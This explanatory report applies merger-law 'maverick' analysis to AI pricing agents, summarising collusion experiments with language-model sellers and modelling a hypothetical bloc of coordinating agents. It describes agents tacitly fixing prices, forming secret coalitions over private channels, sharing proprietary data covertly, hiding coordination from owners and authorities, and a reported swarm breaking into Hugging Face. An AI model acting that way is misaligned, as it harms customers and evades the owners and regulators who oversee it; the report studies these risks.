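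GPT's behavior is instability rather than maverick conduct. A maverick undercuts because doing so is profitable, but GPT earned less than every model it faced. Whether GPT would push prices up or down was also unpredictable. With four GPT sellers, prices usually drifted up to between $2.80 and $3.20, well above the monopoly price, though in two runs they drifted below cost. When GPT faced Claude or DeepSeek, the average price was $1.55 and buyers did almost as well as under competition. When it faced Gemini, the average was $2.06.

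A firm that used such an agent would probably replace it once the firm noticed that its rivals were earning more, so buyers could not count on the low prices to last.

#### How firm the results are

The evidence for differences between the unmixed markets is fairly solid. Claude and Gemini each had a significantly higher index than DeepSeek and GPT, even after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence for an effect of mixing is weaker. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of its unmixed counterparts, and none of the seven effects was significant in the main test after the same kind of correction. In a second test, only the effect for the market with one seller of each model remained significant, and barely so.

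Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. The estimated effect of mixing Gemini with GPT was negative in the first batch and positive in the second, so Lee does not interpret it. The market with one of each model gave almost the same result in both batches.

Lee also used only one prompt and the cheapest models. Garra's experiment suggests that the prompt's wording affects prices. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 charged more than the competitive price in 76 percent of runs when the prompt stressed protecting profits, but in only 29 percent when it mentioned undercutting. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies replace them, though the roles of anchor, follower and unstable seller may remain.

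### A small firm that lives off the others

Agents that run on the same model can also behave differently if their firms differ. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave copies of GPT-4 control of five simulated firms with market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines a common price. The agents also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs.

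In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than they would have under competition, and the price ended 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. The smallest firm produced more than its competitive output and earned over twice its competitive profit.

It is a clear example of a fringe firm. It expanded, but the others could ignore it because its extra output hardly affected the price. Its large gain does not require much strategic skill. The firm's unit cost was $0.95, so it made only 5 cents on each unit at the competitive price of $1. At $1.12, it would make 17 cents, and its profit would more than triple even if it produced nothing extra.

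Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced some of the GPT-4 agents with a program that knew the market's formulas and always chose the most profitable output, given what the others had produced in the previous period. The price fell part of the way to the competitive level when this program ran the largest firm, and almost all the way when it ran the two largest. A second set of experiments, with six firms, gave similar results. Prices averaged up to 15 percent above the competitive level with GPT-4 alone, at most 5 percent above it when the program ran the largest firm, and about the competitive level when it ran the two largest.

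The program did act as a maverick. It ignored the chance that the others would produce more later, much like an agent with a discount factor of zero, and it had enough capacity for this to matter. The smallest firm here had the highest costs, so it had much less to gain by expanding than firm C in the earlier four-firm example, which had only a tenth of the sales but could more than triple them at no cost. A disruptive agent can therefore make a firm a maverick only if the firm has spare capacity and low enough costs to use it.

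Each setting had only two or three runs, and GPT-4 was already an old model when the results appeared. The program also had information a real firm would lack. The experiment is stronger evidence that a large firm can end coordination by refusing to hold back than that a regulator could make such a firm refuse.

### A proof about one seller who breaks away

Experiments can test only a few combinations of agents. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) instead prove a limit on how high prices can stay after one seller stops using its AI agent. The limit holds whatever strategies the other agents follow, as long as they started in equilibrium.

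Collina and colleagues model N sellers offering an identical product that costs nothing to make. Each round, the sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, and the lowest price wins all the sales. In equilibrium, no seller can earn noticeably more by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, a rule that over time does about as well as the best single fixed price would have. In the model, this strategy represents a person who sets prices by hand, mostly choosing what has worked well so far.

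Suppose the lowest-profit seller switches. The proof then has four steps:

1. The sellers' combined profit is at most 1 per round, so the lowest-profit seller was earning at most 1/N.
2. It cannot earn more than that after switching, or the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.
3. Its new strategy does about as well as any fixed price. Therefore no fixed price could have earned it noticeably more than 1/N.
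4. A fixed price p earns p in every round in which all the other sellers charge more. They can therefore all charge more than p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of rounds.

With ten sellers, the others can all charge more than 0.5 in at most 20 percent of rounds, and more than 0.25 in at most 40 percent. If they did so more often, the seller that switched could have earned too much by picking one of those prices and keeping to it. Adding up these limits over all possible prices gives a maximum average market price of

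(1 + ln N)/N.

When one seller breaks away, the average price falls to at most about 60% of its maximum with four sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with a hundred.

Collina and colleagues state the result for any seller with at most the median profit, but the formula holds for such a seller only up to a constant factor. A median seller might have been earning up to 2/N, in which case the same steps give limits of about 0.85 with four sellers and 0.52 with ten. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are few sellers.

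The actual price depends on how the agents respond to price cuts, so the limits do not predict it. If the agents respond to any cut by charging zero forever, the price collapses. It stays near the limit only if they use a much milder punishment, just strong enough to keep a seller from leaving. Collina and colleagues construct such a punishment, in which only one agent responds, choosing its prices at random from a specially designed distribution.

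The result can fail if the seller that switches to a no-regret strategy is the one with the highest profit. For example, the other agents might let one seller charge slightly less than 1 and take every sale, while punishing each other for any price cut. After switching, that seller would keep charging slightly less than 1, because no other price would earn it more.

When several sellers defect, Collina and colleagues don't need to assume anything about the other agents or about what each seller was earning. If M sellers use no-regret strategies, the market price is at most M/e^(M−1), where e is about 2.718. This limit is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four, regardless of how many other AI agents are in the market.

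A single seller that switches can thus limit the whole group's price, as a maverick does. But the second step of the proof shows that switching doesn't increase the seller's profit, so its reason for switching must come from outside the model, such as an owner's distrust of pricing software or pressure from a regulator.

### Agents that adapt to the defector

The proof also assumes that the AI agents chose their strategies before any seller broke away. They may react to what happens, but only by following rules that already made breaking away unprofitable. Collina and colleagues show that the price can stay close to 1 if the agents instead learn which seller has broken away and form a new equilibrium.

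The agents can ignore that seller. They all keep charging 1 and threaten to charge zero forever if one of them cuts its price. The seller that left earns most by charging slightly less than 1, so the market price hardly changes. The second step of the proof no longer holds, because nothing keeps that seller's profit low.

In this equilibrium the defector takes all the sales and the AI agents earn nothing. They have little reason to prefer this outcome, but no reason to leave it, since cutting their price would bring them at most one profitable round. Collina and colleagues describe another equilibrium for markets with at least four sellers, in which one agent competes with the defector for sales while the rest keep charging 1. The AI agents then keep a share of the profit that does not shrink toward zero as the number of sellers grows.

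Ignoring a defector is expensive in this model because the defector can serve every buyer. If its capacity were small, the other agents would lose little by ignoring it, as firms A, B and D could ignore the outsider with 5 units in the earlier example. If the agents adapted in this way, a possible maverick would become a fringe firm. This is an inference from the two models, and none of the experiments tested it with language-model agents.

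### Three like agents and one different one

Lee's experiment did not include a market with three sellers on the same model and a fourth on a different one, which would be the most direct test of a single maverick. Two DeepSeek sellers lowered the price that two Claude sellers could maintain, but one DeepSeek seller among three Claude sellers might have followed their pricing instead. The market with one seller on each model doesn't test this either, because it has no group of like agents to disrupt.

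Garra's experiment comes closer. It added a third seller to a market with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, and this seller set its price at random near the level two competing sellers would charge. Garra compared this with a warning in the prompt and with a system that made the agents pay expected damages for high prices. Adding the seller lowered prices more than either. The two agents ended up charging less than the competitive price for a market that includes such a seller.

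The random seller resembles the motel in the earlier example whose chain advertises the same price everywhere. The other sellers can't influence its pricing by threatening it or giving up customers to it. A profit-seeking maverick might stop undercutting in exchange for a larger share of sales, so Garra's result may overstate a real maverick's effect.

Garra also added a seller instead of replacing one, and the number of sellers can affect prices even when the sellers are all alike. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, three patient agents settled at $2.00, more than two agents charged. Four settled at $1.63, and five had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when their lowest price averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, but they measure all three against the competitive price for two sellers. With four sellers, the competitive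 price is $1.33, so the four agents charged about 23 percent above it, a slightly higher markup than the two agents reached.

A better test would start with four agents running the same model that had settled on a high price, then replace one of them with a different agent. A second version would instead replace that agent with a fresh copy of the same model, to check whether any interruption has the same effect. Both versions would have to run long enough for the three remaining agents to adapt.

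## Would an unusual or fast-improving agent disrupt an AI bloc?

In the pricing experiments, AI agents kept prices high on behalf of the firms that used them. An AI bloc would be a group of AI agents that coordinate on the terms they offer to outsiders, including people. Such a bloc is hypothetical, so any conclusions about it drawn from merger analysis are inferences. The figures in the examples here are also hypothetical.

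### What a bloc could coordinate on

The simplest way for agents to coordinate is on price. Agents that book freight or review contracts, for example, could all quote the same high fee. They could also limit their effort, such as by all doing only quick checks, so that no client sees what a thorough check would find. They could restrict access to data, tools or computing power. Or they could coordinate on whom to deal with, and refuse to work for anyone who also hires an agent outside the bloc.

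The capacity a maverick needs depends on which of these terms it breaks. To bring down a price, it must be able to serve many customers. To defeat a boycott, it only has to serve the people the others turn away. If the bloc is withholding information, one member can end the restraint by publishing the information, which the others cannot take back. An agent too small to affect the price could therefore still act as a maverick by publishing what the bloc withholds.

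The nearest real event is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), who runs the rival AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents were not an AI bloc in this sense because they were not bargaining with anyone. But the incident suggests a limit of the merger analogy, because the incentive constraint assumes that each member weighs its own payoff. An agent that gives up its own reward for the group has no reason to cheat, however impatient it is and however much spare capacity it has. In a group like that, only an agent with a different goal could be a maverick.

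In a more speculative scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, agents beyond human control could earn money, buy their own computing power and form "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Those agents would have their own income to protect or trade. Today's commercial agents earn money for their owners, so a bloc of them would last only as long as the owners allowed it or failed to notice it.

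### Whether a bloc would hold together

Some experiments suggest that AI agents can find common terms without much help. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites one in which models that could not communicate were more likely to make the same choice if they came from the same family. In another, agents doing workplace tasks used a private channel to form coalitions that gained at the rest of the team's expense. Collina and colleagues cite work by Motwani and colleagues showing that language-model agents can secretly share proprietary information. Agents might also be able to show each other their instructions, which would reduce doubt about whether a partner intends to cheat and would be more reliable than any way executives have to reveal their intentions.

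A bloc of AI agents might not be stable, because a company that pays for an agent can inspect, reset or replace it if it holds back. The agents would also have different instructions and information, and many would deal with each other only once, so they would have no later chance to punish one that cheated.

Experiments that mix people and AI agents give some support to both sides. Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents. In a third, prices could be lower in mixed markets than in markets with only people, because the mixed groups had trouble coordinating.

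Owners are a weak safeguard against coordination that they profit from. A seller has little reason to correct an agent that keeps prices high, while a buyer has a strong reason to correct one that doesn't bargain hard with sellers. A bloc is therefore most likely to last among similar agents that deal with each other often and whose owners gain from the coordination. A bloc that worked against the owners' interests would also have to stay hidden from them.

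### An agent that differs from the rest

Suppose five agents, each owned by a different company, review contracts for small businesses. The businesses bring 1,000 contracts a day and will pay up to $10 per review. Each review uses $4 of computing power, and any one agent could handle all 1,000. If they competed, the price would be $4. Instead they all charge $10 and review 200 contracts each, so each agent earns $1,200 a day. An agent that undercuts the others can earn almost $6,000 in one day, but from the next day on they all charge $4 and earn nothing.

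An agent keeps to these terms if its daily discount factor is at least 0.8, which is easy to meet for agents that expect to deal with each other for months. A merger analyst would ask whether any member has a reason to depart from the terms anyway, and whether the others could ignore it if it did.

One agent might have a different goal. Suppose it belongs to a nonprofit and values each dollar that customers save at some fraction of a dollar of its own profit. Leaving the bloc would lose it $1,200 a day and save customers $6,000, so it leaves if it values their savings at more than about 20 cents on the dollar. The others cannot keep it by lowering the price to $8, because its profit from staying and the savings from leaving would both shrink by a third, and the threshold would stay the same. Threatening a price war would not work either, because the agent wants low prices.

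This agent limits the whole group only because it can serve every customer. If it could review just 250 contracts a day, the other four could keep charging $10 for the remaining 750. Together they would earn $4,500 a day instead of $4,800, and could treat the agent as a fringe firm. But a fringe agent can become a maverick faster than a small brewery or coal mine can, because its owner may only need to rent more computing power and run more copies.

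A difference in patience may come from the job rather than the agent. If an agent's assignment has a 30 percent chance of ending each day, and nothing afterwards matters to it, its discount factor is at most 0.7. It would then undercut any price above $4. However, its owner may pass its notes to a successor and train both agents to maximize the company's long-run profit. Then the end of one assignment changes little. The analyst would need to know both what happens when a job ends and how the agent is instructed to treat the future.

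An agent might also misread the others. Suppose one of the five sometimes mistakes a slow day for cheating and starts a ten-day price war, with an average of 40 days of high prices between wars. The average price is then $8.80, so customers gain a little, but the group still charges $10 between wars. The misreading costs the agent's owner money, so the owner has good reason to fix it, as with the unstable GPT sellers in Lee's experiment. If the agents can talk, the others may clear up the misunderstanding.

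An agent with a different goal is more likely to remain a maverick than one that has misread its situation, because an explanation can correct a misreading but will not necessarily change a goal. An analyst would have difficulty identifying such an agent from prices alone, because all three of these agents would cut prices. The analyst could instead change one condition at a time, much as Baker proposed using shocks that affect a single firm. A longer assignment should stop an impatient agent from undercutting, and clearer information about demand should stop a confused one. Neither change should make much difference to the nonprofit's agent. These tests are easier with AI agents than with firms because the analyst can run them on copies, provided that the copies behave in a test as they do at work.

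### An agent that improves faster than the rest

Suppose the five agents start out alike, but one of them becomes 50 cents per review cheaper to run each month. After four months, a review costs it $2. Under the bloc's terms it earns $8 on each of 200 contracts, or $1,600 a day. If it charged just under $4, it could take all 1,000 contracts and earn nearly $2,000 a day. It could keep doing so, because the others would lose money at any lower price. The agent's claim (what it could earn on its own) is now more than it earns from its share of the work, so it has a reason to leave. If it left, the price would fall from $10 to just under $4.

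The bloc can keep the agent by giving it more contracts. To stay, the agent needs about 25 percent of the contracts when a review costs it $2, 33 percent when it costs $1, and 40 percent when it costs nothing. Even if the agent took 40 percent, the other four would together earn $3,600 a day, compared with nothing if it left. The bloc can therefore always afford to keep this agent, and loses it only if the terms change too slowly. Equal shares fixed for a year would fail in the fourth month. Shares revised every three months could last if each revision allowed for the agent's next three months of improvement.

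Expected growth can even make an agent more likely to keep to the bloc's terms. Suppose its profit under those terms grows by 5 percent each period and its discount factor is 0.9. The whole profit stream is then worth about 18 times the first period's profit (1/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05)), compared with 10 times without growth. An agent therefore has more to lose by cheating if its share grows with its ability than if its share is fixed.

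The fast improver could also become the bloc's leader. Once a review costs it $1, it can charge just under $4, earn nearly $3,000 a day and leave the others with nothing, so it can afford a price war and they cannot. If it announced a price of $10 and a large share for itself, the others would probably earn more by following, and customers would pay as much as before. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the larger of two unequal models became the leader in much the same way, and prices stayed high.

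A leader that took too large a share of the contracts would turn its followers into mavericks. If the followers have a daily discount factor of 0.99, each needs only 1 percent of the contracts to make cheating unprofitable, so the leader could in theory take 96 percent. But a follower with 1 percent would be on the verge of cheating, as Coors was in the American beer market. If its discount factor dropped to 0.98, it would need 2 percent and would undercut the leader unless it got that share. An analyst who looked only at the most capable agent would miss the risk that a follower could become the maverick.

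To tell whether a fast improver is a maverick or a leader, the analyst could compare its share of the work with its ability over time and check which agent changes its price first. If its share lags behind its ability and price increases collapse whenever it does not join them, it is probably a maverick. If the others soon match the increases it announces, it is leading them. Either role may be temporary, because once the other agents' costs had also fallen to $1, it would again be one of five similar members, and the bloc would have even more to gain from holding the price at $10.

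People may benefit from a leader that raises standards instead of prices. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading AI company can pull its rivals toward responsible practices more strongly than a company further behind, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He is writing about companies, but an agent that others follow could similarly affect the quality of their work.

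### Whether the others could buy it off

Firms that coordinate tacitly find it hard to compensate a maverick for cooperating. This is why firm C could hold the price at $30 even though a 14 percent share would have won it over. AI agents that can negotiate openly might agree on such a deal in seconds. They could offer money, computing power, data or customers, with each agent contributing part. The analogy with merger law is weakest here, because a maverick that its rivals can easily compensate may have no lasting effect on the price.

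Customers could try to outbid the bloc. In the contract example, the other four agents would pay up to $4,800 a day to stop the fifth from competing. Customers would gain $6,000 a day from competition, so after covering the $1,200 the fifth agent would lose by competing, they could also offer up to $4,800. The offers match only because customers buy the same number of reviews at $4 and at $10. If the high price drove some customers away, customers as a whole would lose more than the bloc gained and could outbid it.

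In practice, customers would have trouble making the offer because there are many of them, each saves only $6 per contract, and each would prefer that someone else paid. A single large customer would not have this problem. One that brought 250 contracts a day would save $1,500 a day, enough to cover the agent's lost profit by itself, though perhaps not enough to beat a determined bloc.

The bloc could not keep every agent by offering it more of the work. If the nonprofit's agent valued each dollar customers saved at 30 cents, it would stay if it got about 30 percent of the work. If it valued each dollar saved at more than a dollar, it would leave even if the others offered it all the work. The agents would also need their own way to enforce the bargain, since courts are unlikely to enforce a promise to keep prices high.

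Open bargaining may leave a record that the authorities can use. A message in which one agent offers another computing power in return for a higher price would be much clearer evidence of coordination than a series of matching prices. But this evidence is available only if someone keeps the messages and the agents cannot hide their meaning.

### Events that would count as losing a maverick AI

An AI agent could lose what makes it a maverick through an acquisition, as a firm can, or in several other ways:

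| Event | What may change | What an analyst would check |
|---|---|---|
| A company with an agent in the bloc buys the maverick agent's owner | The agent has other sales to protect | Whether its new owner would lose money if it cut prices |
| Two AI developers merge | One company decides how both models behave | Whether it will keep both models and train them differently |
| The developer retrains the model | The agent's goal, patience or reading of signals | Whether the old and new versions respond alike to the same offers |
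| The owner switches to the model the other agents use | The agent's responses become more like theirs | Whether it still refuses terms it used to refuse |
| The agent loses computing power or data | It can serve fewer customers | Whether the others can now ignore it |
| The bloc gives it more work or money | It has more to lose by leaving | Whether its prices rose after the payment |

Only the first two events resemble the deals that merger authorities review. Companies generally have to report a large acquisition before they complete it, but a developer can retrain a model without telling a competition authority. The developer may not intend to affect any market. For example, if customers complained about abrupt price changes, it might train an agent to change its prices more gradually, and so remove the behavior that kept other agents' prices down.

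Concentration figures calculated by seller would not show such a change. Suppose the five contract reviewers have equal market shares, and four use the same underlying model while the fifth uses another. If the fifth switches to the common model, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 2,000, even though one model now sets every price. Calculated by model, the index would rise from 6,800 to 10,000.

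That second figure would be a reason to test the agents, but it would not prove harm. Collina and colleagues note that some researchers explain algorithmic collusion by statistical or model-driven links between algorithms, which a shared model could create. But in Lee's experiment, markets with several models were not reliably more competitive than markets with one.

A merger of developers has a similarly uncertain effect. If the companies that use the agents still set the agents' goals, the merger may not change any agent's incentives, as in the earlier case where an outside company bought firm C and ran it as before. The danger to competition is greater if the merged developer shuts down one of the models, or if it earns a share of its users' profits and so gains when they stop competing.

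Adding a new agent may not replace the maverick. Cahyono found that a newcomer, even one running on a different model, often joined its partner's collusion while doing so was still rewarded, but never after the reward stopped. An owner who adds an unusual agent to disrupt a bloc should therefore also check what the agent would gain by going along with the others.

### Whether disruption would help people

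In the contract example, customers save $6,000 a day when the bloc breaks up. The saving may be temporary if one agent has much lower costs than the rest. If it charged just under $4, its competitors would have no work, and their owners might shut them down. The remaining agent could then raise the price to $10 again. Customers are safe from this only if other agents can return quickly.

Disruption can also make customers worse off even as prices fall. Suppose a thorough contract review is worth $10 to a customer and costs the agent $4, while a quick one is worth $4 and costs the agent $1, and customers cannot tell the two apart. If all the agents do thorough reviews and compete on price, customers pay $4 and gain $6 per contract. An agent that switches to quick reviews can charge $3.50, and the others must cut their costs too or lose their customers. Competition eventually brings the price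 down to $1, and customers then gain only $3 per contract.

But if the bloc had been charging $10 for thorough reviews, customers would have gained nothing before the disruption, and even quick reviews at $1 would be an improvement. To judge whether a maverick is helpful, an analyst has to know what the bloc was restraining and what would take its place.

Many people may want some kinds of restraint, such as the AI companies' plans to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress so that safety work could keep up. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged agreement, though Stan (2026),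 in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. A company that refused to slow down would be the maverick. Its customers might get better products sooner, but if the concerns are justified, everyone would share the added risk.

Legislation could bind a company that would refuse a voluntary agreement. In November Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI development. But a US law would not bind developers in China, and Axios reports that the Trump administration rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join it. An outsider's ability to defeat the restraint depends partly on how close it is to the leading companies. If it is far behind, they can slow down for a while without losing their lead, much as a coordinating group can ignore a fringe firm.
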